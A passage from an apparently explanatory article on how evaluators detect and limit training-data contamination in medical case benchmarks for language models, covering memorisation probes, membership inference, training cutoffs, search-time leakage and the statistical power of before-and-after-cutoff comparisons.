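A random report is also an imperfect control. From the first half of a chest scan report, a model can predict that the second half will be about the chest, whereas the random report may describe a knee. The model's continuation should therefore resemble the true ending more closely than the random report does, even if the model has never seen the chest report. Another chest report with similar findings would be a stricter control.

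*EarlyDx* also offers an indirect argument against memorisation. A model that remembered these patients should do well even on diagnoses that the admission record does not state, but models not trained specifically for the benchmark found only 3 to 31 per cent of them.

### Asking for the journal or the authors

Chiu and colleagues also asked the models to name a report's journal from its title, and its authors from its title and journal. The models failed at both tasks and often invented references.

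A correct list of authors would have been strong evidence of exposure, much stronger than a correct journal name, because the list is almost impossible to guess. The journal *Cureus* alone supplied 226 of the VivaBench cases, so a model that always answered "Cureus" would be right about a fifth of the time.

Wrong answers are weak evidence too. Fu and colleagues note that this kind of test fails when training does not preserve the link between a text and the details of its source. News stories and quizzes often retell a case without listing its authors, so a model could have learned about the athlete and the toothpick without learning Helen Shields's name.

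### Statistical tests of membership

Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a model's probabilities whether it trained on a given text. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A model that trained repeatedly on the athlete's case might give "toothpick" an unusually high probability at the point where the report reveals it.

Many tests start from perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token:

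perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The simplest test classifies a text as seen if its perplexity is below a threshold. A variant called Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the assumption that an unseen text contains more tokens the model finds very unlikely. Other tests compare the model's probabilities for the text with its probabilities for a slightly altered copy, or with those of a second model that has not trained on the text.

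Fu and colleagues tried several such measures on open models whose training texts were known. For each dataset, they took up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts and calculated how often a seen text looked more familiar than an unseen one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On pretraining data, the averages for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B ranged from 49 to 53 per cent, depending on the dataset. On one dataset used for fine-tuning, the best measure reached 99 per cent. The researchers suspect that in pretraining, with its far larger datasets, models mostly learn general patterns instead of individual texts.

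The tests can also appear to work when they do not. When Fu and colleagues took the seen texts from one subject area and the unseen texts from another, the result depended mainly on which area was easier to predict. This is a particular problem for case reports, where the obvious comparison is between old cases, which a model may have seen, and new ones, which it probably has not. New cases may mention new drugs or diseases, and could look unfamiliar for that reason alone.

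### An audit of four detection methods

In June 2026, *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* reported how four detection methods performed on models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers tested four open models on three public benchmarks and added a fifth model for another, OmniMedVQA. The control was BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical image questions. If a method also flags BLIP-2, it is probably detecting something other than exposure to the benchmark.

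Two of the methods failed this check. Both relied on Min-K%++, a version of Min-K% that adjusts each token's score for how uncertain the model was at that point. In the median comparison, the researchers took the tested model's score on a question, subtracted the other models' median score, and treated a large gap as a sign that the model had trained on the question. On the SLAKE-En benchmark, the models CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision each had large gaps on about 24 per cent of the questions, above the researchers' limit of 5 per cent.

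The researchers listed the 25 questions that looked most familiar to each model and compared the lists. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had identical lists, although by chance they would share fewer than one question on average. At first the researchers took this as a sign of shared training data. Then they added BLIP-2, which had large gaps on 19.8 per cent of the questions and the same list of 25 as the other two models.

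They explain the failure of the median comparison with a simple model. Leaving out random noise, a model's score s on a question is:

s = g·e + b + δ

Here e is how easy the question is, g is how strongly this model's scores rise with easiness, b is the model's general tendency to score high or low, and δ is the effect of memorisation. If g̃ and b̃ are the median values of g and b, subtracting the median score leaves approximately:

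(g − g̃)·e + (b − b̃) + δ

If g is above the median, an easy question gives a large gap even when δ is zero. On SLAKE-En, two of the four original models had unusually low scores throughout, which lowered the median. The remaining models therefore looked suspicious on the easiest questions, mostly ones with short, fixed answers such as yes or no. In a simulation with no memorisation, a model still had large gaps on 30.7 per cent of the examples.

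The remaining two methods held up better. One was an image search that compared each benchmark image with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, which the researchers considered a likely source of training data. The search flagged 19.8 per cent of SLAKE-En images with one image-comparison model and 4.2 per cent with a stricter one. The researchers looked at all 20 flagged images and found at most one possible duplicate. The rest showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients. The answers to the flagged questions were also not measurably easier for the models to predict.

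The order test relies on benchmarks being released as files with the questions in a fixed order. A model that trained on the file may give the questions a higher probability in that order than in a shuffled one. The researchers compared the published order with 10,000 shuffles. On OmniMedVQA, the test was positive for all five models studied and negative for BLIP-2, which is good evidence that the five had trained on that collection. On PathVQA, another benchmark, it was positive for LLaVA-OneVision but also for BLIP-2. The researchers attributed this to the order of the file, which probably groups questions by their source slide. On the three main benchmarks, only one positive result passed every check, for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En (p = 0.0005).

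The order test can show that a model trained on a benchmark file, but it cannot show whether the model saw a particular case. It also misses cases the model saw in a journal article, news coverage or a later review, because these do not follow the benchmark's order.

### Why a negative result does not rule out exposure

The studies that Fu and colleagues reviewed found that larger models memorise more, and they agree that models usually need to train on a text several times before they can reproduce it word for word. A model could therefore learn something from training once on a case report and still fail every completion probe.

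A negative probe result may be only weak evidence that a model has not seen a case. Suppose a model has trained on 50 of a benchmark's 100 cases, and a probe detects one in ten of those and never raises a false alarm. The probe flags five cases. The model has trained on 45 of the other 95, so a negative result lowers the probability that it has seen a case only from 50 to 47 per cent. Real probes may detect even less, since Meditron-7B almost never reproduced long passages from the PubMed Central articles it had trained on.

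Paraphrases are a second problem. A search for identical strings misses a case that a journalist or reviewer has retold, and so does a completion probe if the model learned the retelling instead of the original. Fu and colleagues call this indirect contamination and describe two other routes. Developers may train one model on text written by another that had seen the case, and OpenAI trains on some of its users' conversations. A doctor who tests a chatbot by pasting in a case could therefore add that case to the training data. Sarma and colleagues guarded against this by choosing companies whose terms barred training on the study data.

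Even when a case has not been paraphrased, a model can remember the answer but not the wording, as Li and colleagues found with exam questions. A probe that asks for the second sentence of a report cannot detect this. A better probe would ask for a specific detail that nobody could work out from the rest of the case. Researchers have tested models' memory of novels similarly, by removing a character's name and asking the model to fill it in. For the athlete, an evaluator could supply the presentation and ask for the length of the object that the doctors found. If a model answered "5 centimetres", and also gave similar details correctly in many other cases, recall would be the most likely explanation. The details must be impossible to guess, though, unlike most of the exam questions that models rebuilt for Nananukul and Kejriwal.

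Fu and colleagues found eight assumptions behind the detection methods in 50 papers, and concluded that six can fail under some conditions. The other two, including the one behind fill-in-the-detail probes, are hard to check because their requirements are so specific. Evaluators can also look for recall indirectly by comparing accuracy on cases from before and after the training cutoff. This comparison does not depend on whether the model has memorised any wording.

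## Selecting cases published after a model's training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised a case that became public only after its developer had finished collecting training data. Evaluators who rely on this need two dates, the model's cutoff and the case's first appearance, and they also have to keep the published answer out of the model's reach during the test. A careful version of the procedure has five steps:

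1. Find the training cutoff of the exact model version under test.
2. Date each case by its first public appearance in any form, and keep only those that appeared after the cutoff.
3. Leave a margin of a few months after the cutoff, in case the developer's date is too early.
4. Turn off web search, or restrict the model to a collection of documents that does not include the case.
5. Run the test promptly, before a newer model with a later cutoff replaces the one under test.

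### One window for all models or one for each

Models in the same study usually have different cutoffs. Evaluators can use a shared window starting after the latest cutoff, so that every model answers the same cases, or a separate window for each model starting after its own cutoff, which leaves more cases for models with earlier cutoffs. NEJM now publishes about three CPCs a month. If one model's cutoff is September 2024 and another's is January 2025, a shared window excludes about a dozen cases that could have been used to test the first model. With separate windows, the two models answer partly different cases, so a gap between their scores may only mean that one set was harder.

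Researchers who test AI forecasts of news events have the same problem. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, drops a question for a model if the events began before that model's cutoff. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs can seem better at forecasting than they are, because many of the events were already under way when their training data ended. The equivalent rule for medical cases would exclude a case if any information about the patient was public before the model's cutoff, even if the diagnosis was published later.

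*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) offers evidence that a model's forecasting error depends on its own training cutoff. Error is measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. If newer questions were simply harder, both models should have worsened at the same time. Human forecasters did about equally well on the older and newer questions, with errors of 0.232 and 0.243, while the models' average error rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

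The researchers had told the models to act as if they did not know the outcomes of the older questions, but this evidently did not work. The same instruction probably can't make an old medical case usable either. The jump may be smaller for case reports, though, since most patients get far less coverage than news events.

A study can report both results: each model's accuracy in its own window, and a ranking based on the shared one.

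### The newest 56 cases in SDBench

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built SDBench, an interactive benchmark of 304 cases from 2017 to 2025, and MAI-DxO, a simulated panel of doctors. They developed MAI-DxO on the 248 older cases and held out the 56 newest, from 2024 and 2025.

The 56 cases served two purposes. One was to check for memorisation, which requires cases newer than the cutoffs of the underlying models. The other was to check for over-tuning. MAI-DxO does not change a model's weights, but its designers could have adjusted the prompts and the panel's roles until they happened to suit the 248 development cases. The team therefore ran no version of the system on the 56 cases until the design was final. The over-tuning check requires cases that the designers have not used to adjust the system, whatever their publication date, so unseen cases from 2017 would have worked just as well.

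With o3 as the underlying model and no spending limit, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 81.9 per cent of all 304 cases and 47 of the newest 56 (83.9 per cent), which implies about 81.5 per cent on the older 248. Accuracy was slightly higher on the newest cases, whereas heavy reliance on recall or over-tuning should have lowered it. However, 56 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the newer cases may have been easier.

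The 21 physicians worked only on the newest 56 cases. They averaged 19.9 per cent, and the best reached 41 per cent. They gave 764 diagnoses and spent just under 12 minutes on each case. The study's main chart plots their results beside the AI systems' results on all 304 cases, so the 83.9 per cent is the fairer figure to compare them with. The physicians also had to make their requests one at a time, while the AI systems could send several together. When Nori and colleagues restricted MAI-DxO in the same way on the 56 cases, its accuracy did not change.

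How well these cases guard against memorisation depends on the model. In the main text, Nori and colleagues write that the majority appeared after the cutoffs of the models they report on, but a figure caption describes the cases as "provably outside the training corpora". NEJM's numbering shows that the caption's claim is too strong. The journal numbers its CPCs within each year, and the most recent when the researchers finished was the 18th of 2025, so at least 38 of the 56 cases must be from 2024.

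According to Buckley and colleagues, o3's main training data ends on 31 May 2024. About 15 of the 56 cases probably came out before then, so "majority" is right for o3 but "provably outside" is not. Nori and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, whose developer gives a cutoff of January 2025. At least 38 of the 56 cases are older than that, so "majority" is wrong for this model.

The researchers also ran MAI-DxO on the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness on 26 June 2025, the day NEJM published it. Memorisation is almost impossible in this case, but the published diagnosis could still have influenced the test results MAI-DxO received. In SDBench, another language model simulates the hospital. It has the full article, including the diagnosis, and makes up plausible results for tests that the article does not report. MAI-DxO suspected Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of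 immune cells called histiocytes, and ordered a biopsy. The hospital model, which had the correct diagnosis, invented a biopsy result consistent with the disease. A real biopsy might have shown the same, and physicians who checked 508 of the hospital model's replies found none that gave away a diagnosis.

### How the CaBot study chose its cases

CaBot, the diagnostic system built by Buckley and colleagues, writes a full discussion of a case in the style of a CPC expert. To test whether physicians could tell its discussions from the experts', the researchers started with the CPCs published from 2023 to 27 February 2025. They removed nine used in development and any mainly about treatment. They also removed cases in which the expert already knew the diagnosis, had cared for the patient, had shown figures or tables, or had used information missing from "Presentation of Case". They then took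 the 29 most recent remaining cases to reduce the risk of memorisation. Five physicians reviewed 27 of these cases, including four that were reviewed twice, and correctly identified the writer as human or AI in 16 of 62 judgements.

The most recent cases can still include some published before a model's training cutoff. CaBot used o3 for this test, and NEJM published only about 30 CPCs between o3's cutoff and the end of February 2025. Unless the exclusions removed hardly any of those, some of the 29 cases must predate the cutoff. This probably matters less here than in a test of accuracy, because the physicians judged the writing and the argument, but a model that had memorised an expert's published discussion could imitate it better.

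CaBot could also have found the answer through its retrieval system. Before writing, it searches more than 6,000 past CPCs for the two most similar presentations and gives o3 the experts' discussions of them as examples of style. For the athlete who had swallowed a toothpick, the closest match would be his own case, which includes Helen Shields's differential diagnosis. The researchers therefore excluded each test case from its own search and ended the collection at o3's cutoff. These steps stop CaBot from looking up the case, but o3 may still have memorised it during training.

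Fewer than a tenth of the 377 cases in CPC-Bench's diagnosis task were published after o3's training cutoff. Buckley and colleagues found that every model performed similarly on cases from before and after its cutoff, but with so few newer cases, this is only weak evidence that memorisation did not inflate the scores. They also tested CaBot on referral letters, whose dates matter much less because the letters are unpublished.

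### Stated and measured cutoffs

Developers may not state a model's training cutoff, or may state it incorrectly. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. The questions covered events that nobody could have predicted exactly, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates when a model's average score dropped sharply.

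Developers had stated no cutoff for 12 of the 35 models in the comparison. For 20 of the other 23, the last measured drop came in or before the stated month. For the remaining three, it came later, indicating that their training data covered events after the stated cutoff. The gap was about one month for Grok-3, two for Grok-4 and seven for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A three-month margin would have been enough for both Grok models but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

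| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | none | July 2024 | July 2024 |

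Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before the cutoff stated by its developer. An evaluator who relied on the model's date would have treated cases published between the two dates as new, although the model could have been trained on them.

A measured drop in a model's scores also doesn't reliably date the last document in its training data. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and to 0.05 in December 2024. Between those dates its coverage of events was patchy, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest may reflect separate stages of training. A model may also have trained on some documents from after its last drop, but too few to affect its answers about the news. Some models decline to discuss recent events whether or not their training data covered them. Grok-4's refusals rose from 6.5 to 77 per cent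 around its cutoff. Evaluators should still use the stated cutoff if the measured one is earlier.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that one date cannot describe all of a model's training data. They measured how well open models predicted monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles. RedPajama predicted versions from 2019 best, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers traced such mismatches to old pages in new collections of web text and to near-duplicates that filters had missed. A model can therefore have trained on a recent case even if it seems years out of date.

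### Other ways a recent date can mislead

A stated cutoff usually refers to pretraining. Developers then train the model further on examples and human feedback, and some of this material may be newer than the cutoff. A company trying to improve its model's medical answers might well use recent case reports at this stage, and might not update its stated cutoff.

If a model's weights can be downloaded, they cannot contain a case that first appeared after their release date. The release date gives no such guarantee for a model behind an online service, because the company can update the model without changing its name. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises researchers to record the company's version label and the exact dates of use, and to keep transcripts. If the company does not guarantee a stable version, researchers should report that as a limitation.

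The case may also be older than its journal date. Hospitals hold a clinicopathological conference (CPC) before it is published as an article, and doctors may have presented an ordinary case at a congress or posted a preprint before the case report appeared. An evaluator who goes by the date of the journal issue would count such a case as new. Searching the web for the diagnosis together with two or three unusual details would find some of these earlier versions, but not a recorded talk posted under a vague title.

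A model cannot recall a patient's case report that was first published after its training cutoff, but its training data may include nearly identical older cases, such as those in the review of 68 patients who had swallowed toothpicks. Evaluators could search the older literature for close matches and report accuracy separately for cases with and without one.

### Finding the answer during the test

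Search-time leakage occurs when a model finds the published answer through a search tool during the test. Using cases published after the training cutoff does not prevent this, because the cases are already online with their diagnoses.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage on six sets of medical questions. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open model that searches the web in repeated steps and leaves a full record of what it reads. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether any page the agent opened revealed the answer. On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian exam questions, this happened for 507 of 2,089 questions, almost a quarter. It was less common on MedXpertQA, a more recent benchmark, but still happened for 23 of 2,450 questions.

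The agent usually adopted a leaked answer quickly. On MedMCQA, 19 per cent of its provisional answers were correct at the step where the leak occurred and 79 per cent at the next. However, the researchers estimated that the effect on whole benchmarks was at most 4 per cent. Search raised the agent's accuracy on MedMCQA from 72 to 87 per cent. Accuracy was 90 per cent on questions where its searches had turned up no sign of the benchmark, so most of the gain probably came from legitimate sources.

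Commercial systems have the same weakness. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the first 100 questions in MedQA, a set of US licensing exam questions. It answered 99 of the 100 correctly with search and 97 without, so the leaked answers probably added no more than two points. They could raise scores much more on hard new cases that the model could not solve without search.

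Restricting the search to medical literature may not prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the research index PubMed, found no leaked answers for the same 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78 per cent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Case reports are in PubMed too, often with the diagnosis in the title or abstract, so a benchmark built from them would probably leak in the same way.

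Wang and colleagues recommend giving all systems the same closed collection to search, publishing complete search records, and controlling access to benchmark files. Controlling access does little to protect published cases, because the articles themselves stay online.

### How recent cases expire

A case published after one model's cutoff may fall before the cutoff of a newer model. GPT-5.1's cutoff is September 2024, and *WorldReasoner* lists GPT-5.4's as August 2025. NEJM published more than 30 CPCs in the eleven months between those dates. These cases are too recent to be in GPT-5.1's training data but may be in GPT-5.4's.

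The table shows how many of SDBench's 56 held-out cases were published after each model's training cutoff. The counts for o3 and GPT-5.1 are estimates that assume cases were published at an even rate in 2024.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Post-cutoff cases among the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 56 |
| o3 | May 2024 | about 40 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | at most 18 |
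| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 0 |

SDBench's newest case was published no more than about two months before GPT-5.4's training cutoff. All of CPC-Bench's cases, including the 29 chosen for the physicians' review, also predate that cutoff, since its newest CPC is from February 2025 and its newest Image Challenge case is from May 2025. Models released since GPT-5.4 probably have cutoffs at least as late, so neither benchmark is likely to contain any post-cutoff cases for the models current in late 2026.

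CPC-Bench still accepts new models on its leaderboard. Keeping the main test set private protects the benchmark's own questions and annotations, but NEJM published all the cases behind them in May 2025 or earlier. If a model's training cutoff is later than that, the publication dates cannot rule out contamination, though they do not prove that the model trained on any particular case.

An evaluator who started again in December 2026 with GPT-5.4 could choose from about 45 CPCs published from September 2025 to November 2026. A three-month margin would reduce this to about 36. For a model with a cutoff at the end of April 2026, about 20 would be available without any margin. Some benchmarks deal with expiry by adding new cases automatically.

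### What authors have to report

Readers can check whether a case was published after a model's training cutoff only if authors report the relevant dates. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is the main guideline, and includes a checklist. It requires authors to give the model's name, version and last date of training, and the dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop the model and to evaluate it. For closed models, authors must also give the date of the test. If the developer has not disclosed some of this information, authors should say so.

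REFINE, a checklist that takes many of its examples from radiology, explicitly addresses contamination. It recommends that authors report the model's training cutoff and the date the dataset became public, because a model may have trained on any dataset released before its cutoff. The dataset's release date can be misleading for case benchmarks. SDBench, for example, dates from 2025, but most of its cases are years older. TRIPOD-LLM requires a date range, which for SDBench would be 2017 to 2025, but that range would not show how many cases were published after a given model's cutoff. Reporting the number of post-cutoff cases for each model and its accuracy on them would be more informative.

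A third checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, is specifically for studies of how accurate language models are in health care. It first appeared in 2024, and Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*. Its items include the model's identity and specification, and how researchers handled random variation in the model's answers.

Many studies do not report the exact version of the model they used, and without it a reader often cannot look up the training cutoff. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, used items from MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM to review 246 radiology studies published between the end of November 2022 and December 2024. All the studies named the model, but only 28 per cent gave its exact version and 36 per cent the date of use. Reporting of these two items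 was no better in studies published after TRIPOD-LLM came out in July 2024, though many of their authors had probably finished writing by then.

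## How much a small set of recent cases can show

Even a study that dates its model and cases correctly may have too few post-cutoff cases to support firm conclusions. NEJM publishes about three CPCs a month, so a study that tests a model within a year of its training cutoff has perhaps 30 new cases to use. Chance can easily move a score on 30 cases by ten points, and the effect of memorisation may be no larger.

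### Llama 3.1 on 22 new cases

*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The researchers started with 70 CPCs that others had already used to test GPT-4. All 70 had appeared before Llama's pretraining ended in December 2023, so they added 22 cases published between January and July 2024. The model had no internet access. Two physicians independently scored its lists of diagnoses, agreed on 72 of the 92, and settled the rest by discussion.

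Llama's list included the final diagnosis in 49 of the 70 older cases (70.0 per cent) and 16 of the 22 newer ones (72.7 per cent). If the model had memorised the older cases, it should have scored higher on them. The researchers cite the similar scores to address the concern that nobody outside Meta knows what the model was trained on.

A confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result from a limited sample, shows how much weight those scores can bear. If p₁ is the accuracy on n₁ older cases and p₂ the accuracy on n₂ newer ones, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is:

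(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Llama scored 2.7 percentage points higher on the newer cases than on the older ones. The two terms under the square root are 0.0030 for the older cases and 0.0090 for the newer ones. The square root of their sum is about 0.110, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 21.5 points, so the interval runs from −19 to +24 points. These results are compatible with Llama being far worse on new cases than on old ones, or far better.

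The formula is only a rough approximation for samples this small. Newcombe's method, which suits them better, gives an interval of −20 to +21 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the approximation.

Three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the 22 newer cases, each of which counts for 4.5 percentage points. If Llama had missed two more of them, its score would have been 64 per cent, lower than on the older cases. Buckley and colleagues list limited statistical power as a weakness of their comparison between Llama and GPT-4, but not of the comparison between old and new cases.

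### A fall of six points for o1-preview

Brodeur and colleagues made the same comparison for o1-preview, whose pretraining ended in October 2023. Their 143 CPCs date from 2021 to September 2024. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8 per cent of the cases from before the cutoff and 73.5 per cent of those from after it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). If the true accuracy were the same in both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large in 59 per cent of such studies.

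The main text does not give the size of each group, but only one pair of counts fits the accuracy reported for each group, the total of 143 cases, and the overall accuracy of 78.3 per cent. The model must have been right on 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones. A chi-squared test on these counts, with continuity correction, also gives p = 0.59. The interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −23 to +10 percentage points.

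| Model and measure | Older cases | Post-cutoff cases | Difference (newer minus older) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, diagnosis anywhere in list | 49 of 70 | 16 of 22 | +2.7 points | −19 to +24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, diagnosis listed first | 29 of 70 | 10 of 22 | +4.0 points | −20 to +28 |
| o1-preview, diagnosis anywhere in list | 87 of 109 | 25 of 34 | −6.3 points | −23 to +10 |

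The two models' results are in opposite directions, but their intervals overlap so much that they don't conflict. Both results would be plausible if the true effect were a fall of five points or no fall.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data are surprising enough. A small study rarely produces such data, so a finding of "no significant difference" may only reflect the study's size. It is not evidence that a model has memorised nothing.

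In the formula for an inflated score, S = m + (1 − m)A, m is the share of the older cases whose answers the model recalled. If the two groups are equally hard apart from recall, S is o1-preview's accuracy on the older cases (0.798) and A is its accuracy on the newer ones (0.735), so m = (0.798 − 0.735)/(1 − 0.735) ≈ 0.24. Taken at face value, this non-significant difference would mean that the model had recalled the answers to about 24 per cent of the older cases.

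The point estimate also deserves little trust, because the study cannot distinguish between a model that remembers half the older CPCs and one that remembers none. At the low end of the interval, accuracy on the newer cases is 23 points below accuracy on the older ones, and the same formula gives a recalled share of just over half. At the high end, there is no sign of recall.

Researchers can measure the same weakness before a study by calculating its statistical power, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent on old cases and 70 per cent on new ones, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect the fall about one time in five with the 109 old and 34 new cases used for o1-preview. With the 70 and 22 cases used for Llama, it would do so about one time in seven. For an 80 per cent chance of detection with o1-preview's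 group sizes, accuracy would have to drop from 80 to about 54 per cent, a larger fall than almost anyone suspects.

Some comparisons are even weaker. Shieh, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy*, gave ChatGPT the history sections of 63 published case reports on diseases that also appear in practice questions for the US licensing exam. The correct diagnosis was among its first three in 47 of them. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the 54 reports published before 2021 and the 9 published after.

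With only nine newer cases, a statistically significant difference was unlikely. Suppose ChatGPT had solved the same total of 47 cases, made up of 5 of the 9 newer ones and 42 of the 54 older ones. That is a gap of 22 percentage points, yet Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would still give p = 0.21. Shieh and colleagues list the age of most of their cases as a limitation and leave open whether ChatGPT was repeating something it had read.

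Larger studies give more precise estimates, but not precise enough to exclude moderate recall. Buckley and colleagues found that o3 was correct in 84 per cent of CPC-Bench cases. If about 30 of the 377 cases were new to the model and accuracy were the same in both groups, the interval for the difference in accuracy would still extend about 14 points in each direction. For the MAI-DxO panel system, the 56 newest SDBench cases, not all of which were published after the cutoff, give an interval of −8 to +13 points.

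None of this makes memorisation likely. The wide interval also includes zero, and chance alone could easily produce the six-point fall for o1-preview. Differences in difficulty between the old and new cases could also hide a real effect or imitate one. For example, a model that recalls old answers may score the same on new cases if the new cases are easier.

### How many cases would be enough

An evaluator can work out the required number of cases before starting. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation for the number in each group is:

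n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent. For a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 and the squared difference is 0.01, which gives about 290 cases in each group.

It is harder to collect enough cases from after the training cutoff than from before it. CPC-Bench's 377 diagnostic CPCs span just over ten years, or about 37 a year. At that rate, 290 new ones would take nearly eight years to appear.

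| True accuracy, older to newer cases | Share of older cases recalled, by the simple formula | Cases needed in each group | Years of new CPCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 20% | 1,091 | 29 |
| 80% to 70% | 33% | 291 | 8 |
| 80% to 60% | 50% | 79 | 2 |
| 80% to 50% | 60% | 36 | 1 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many cases, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. A year of CPCs is enough to detect a model that recalls 60 per cent of the older cases. A model that recalls 20 per cent of them would gain five points, enough to change its place on many leaderboards, but an evaluator would need 29 years of new CPCs to detect that gain reliably.

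An evaluator may decide in advance to look only for a fall on new cases, because memorisation cannot make a model worse on old cases unless the recall is misleading. A one-sided test at the same significance level needs 229 new cases to detect a ten-point fall, down from about 290. Collecting that many CPCs would take a little over six years, longer than any model stays current. The gap between the cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 would yield only about as many diagnostic CPCs as Brodeur and colleagues had for o1-preview. Open-access journals publish case reports much faster than NEJM, so benchmarks built from their reports can reach these numbers sooner.

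### Sixty-one cases, twenty runs each

A language model can give different answers to the same case, so researchers sometimes run every case many times. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran each of 61 NEJM cases 20 times in each of three conditions. In one condition, the model saw only the case. In the other two, it also saw a clinician's differential diagnosis and suggested next steps. These came from an expert in one condition, and in the other they were misleading and left out the correct diagnosis. The study covers eight models in 21 configurations, many of which differ only in how much reasoning the model does before answering.

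The cases came from a pool of 78 published between January 2024 and January 2026. A clinician excluded 17, mostly because the opening presentation did not contain enough information to reach the diagnosis. That left 61 usable cases, or about 29 a year. At this rate, collecting 290 would take ten years.

To check for contamination, Lopez and colleagues divided the cases at the end of each model's stated cutoff month. They could compare the two groups for 17 configurations, but not for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which had no cases from before their cutoffs, or for the two Qwen models, whose developer had stated no cutoff. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list when the model worked without a clinician's input.

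| Model | Stated cutoff | Cases before and after | Change on newer cases, by configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without reasoning | September 2024 | 18 and 43 | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5, four reasoning levels | October 2024 | 22 and 39 | +1.4 to +4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Pro | January 2025 | 31 and 30 | +4.2 to +7.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 31 and 30 | −8.8 to −3.3 points |
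| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | 41 and 20 | +0.4 to +3.3 points |

On average, accuracy was 0.8 points higher on the newer cases. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly worse on them, and whether its decline is statistically significant depends on what counts as an observation. In its basic configuration, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 66.0 per cent, which the first version of the study reported as significant (p = 0.008). Treating all 1,220 runs as independent observations and correcting for 17 comparisons gives that p-value.

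In the revised version, Lopez and colleagues averaged the 20 runs of each case and compared the 31 older cases with the 30 newer ones. They used a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the cases between the two groups to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. In this analysis, no model did significantly better on cases from before its cutoff. The supplementary table still lists the old p-values, some of them marked as significant, so a reader who looks only at the table will get the wrong result.

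The revised method is the right one because running a case again shows how consistently the model handles that patient but provides no information about other patients. In the study's separate set of six patient vignettes, GPT-4o working alone included the correct diagnosis in every run on five of them. One of those five had 460 runs, and the runs after the first few added almost no information.

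Statisticians express this with the correlation between runs of the same case, usually written ρ. With n cases and R runs of each, the runs carry about as much information as this many independent observations:

nR / [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

Every run counts as an independent observation if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, the model always succeeds or always fails on a given case, and the formula reduces to n. Lopez and colleagues do not report ρ. If it were 0.7, 20 runs of each of 30 cases would be equivalent to about 42 independent observations, not 600, and a thousand runs of each case would be equivalent to only about 43.

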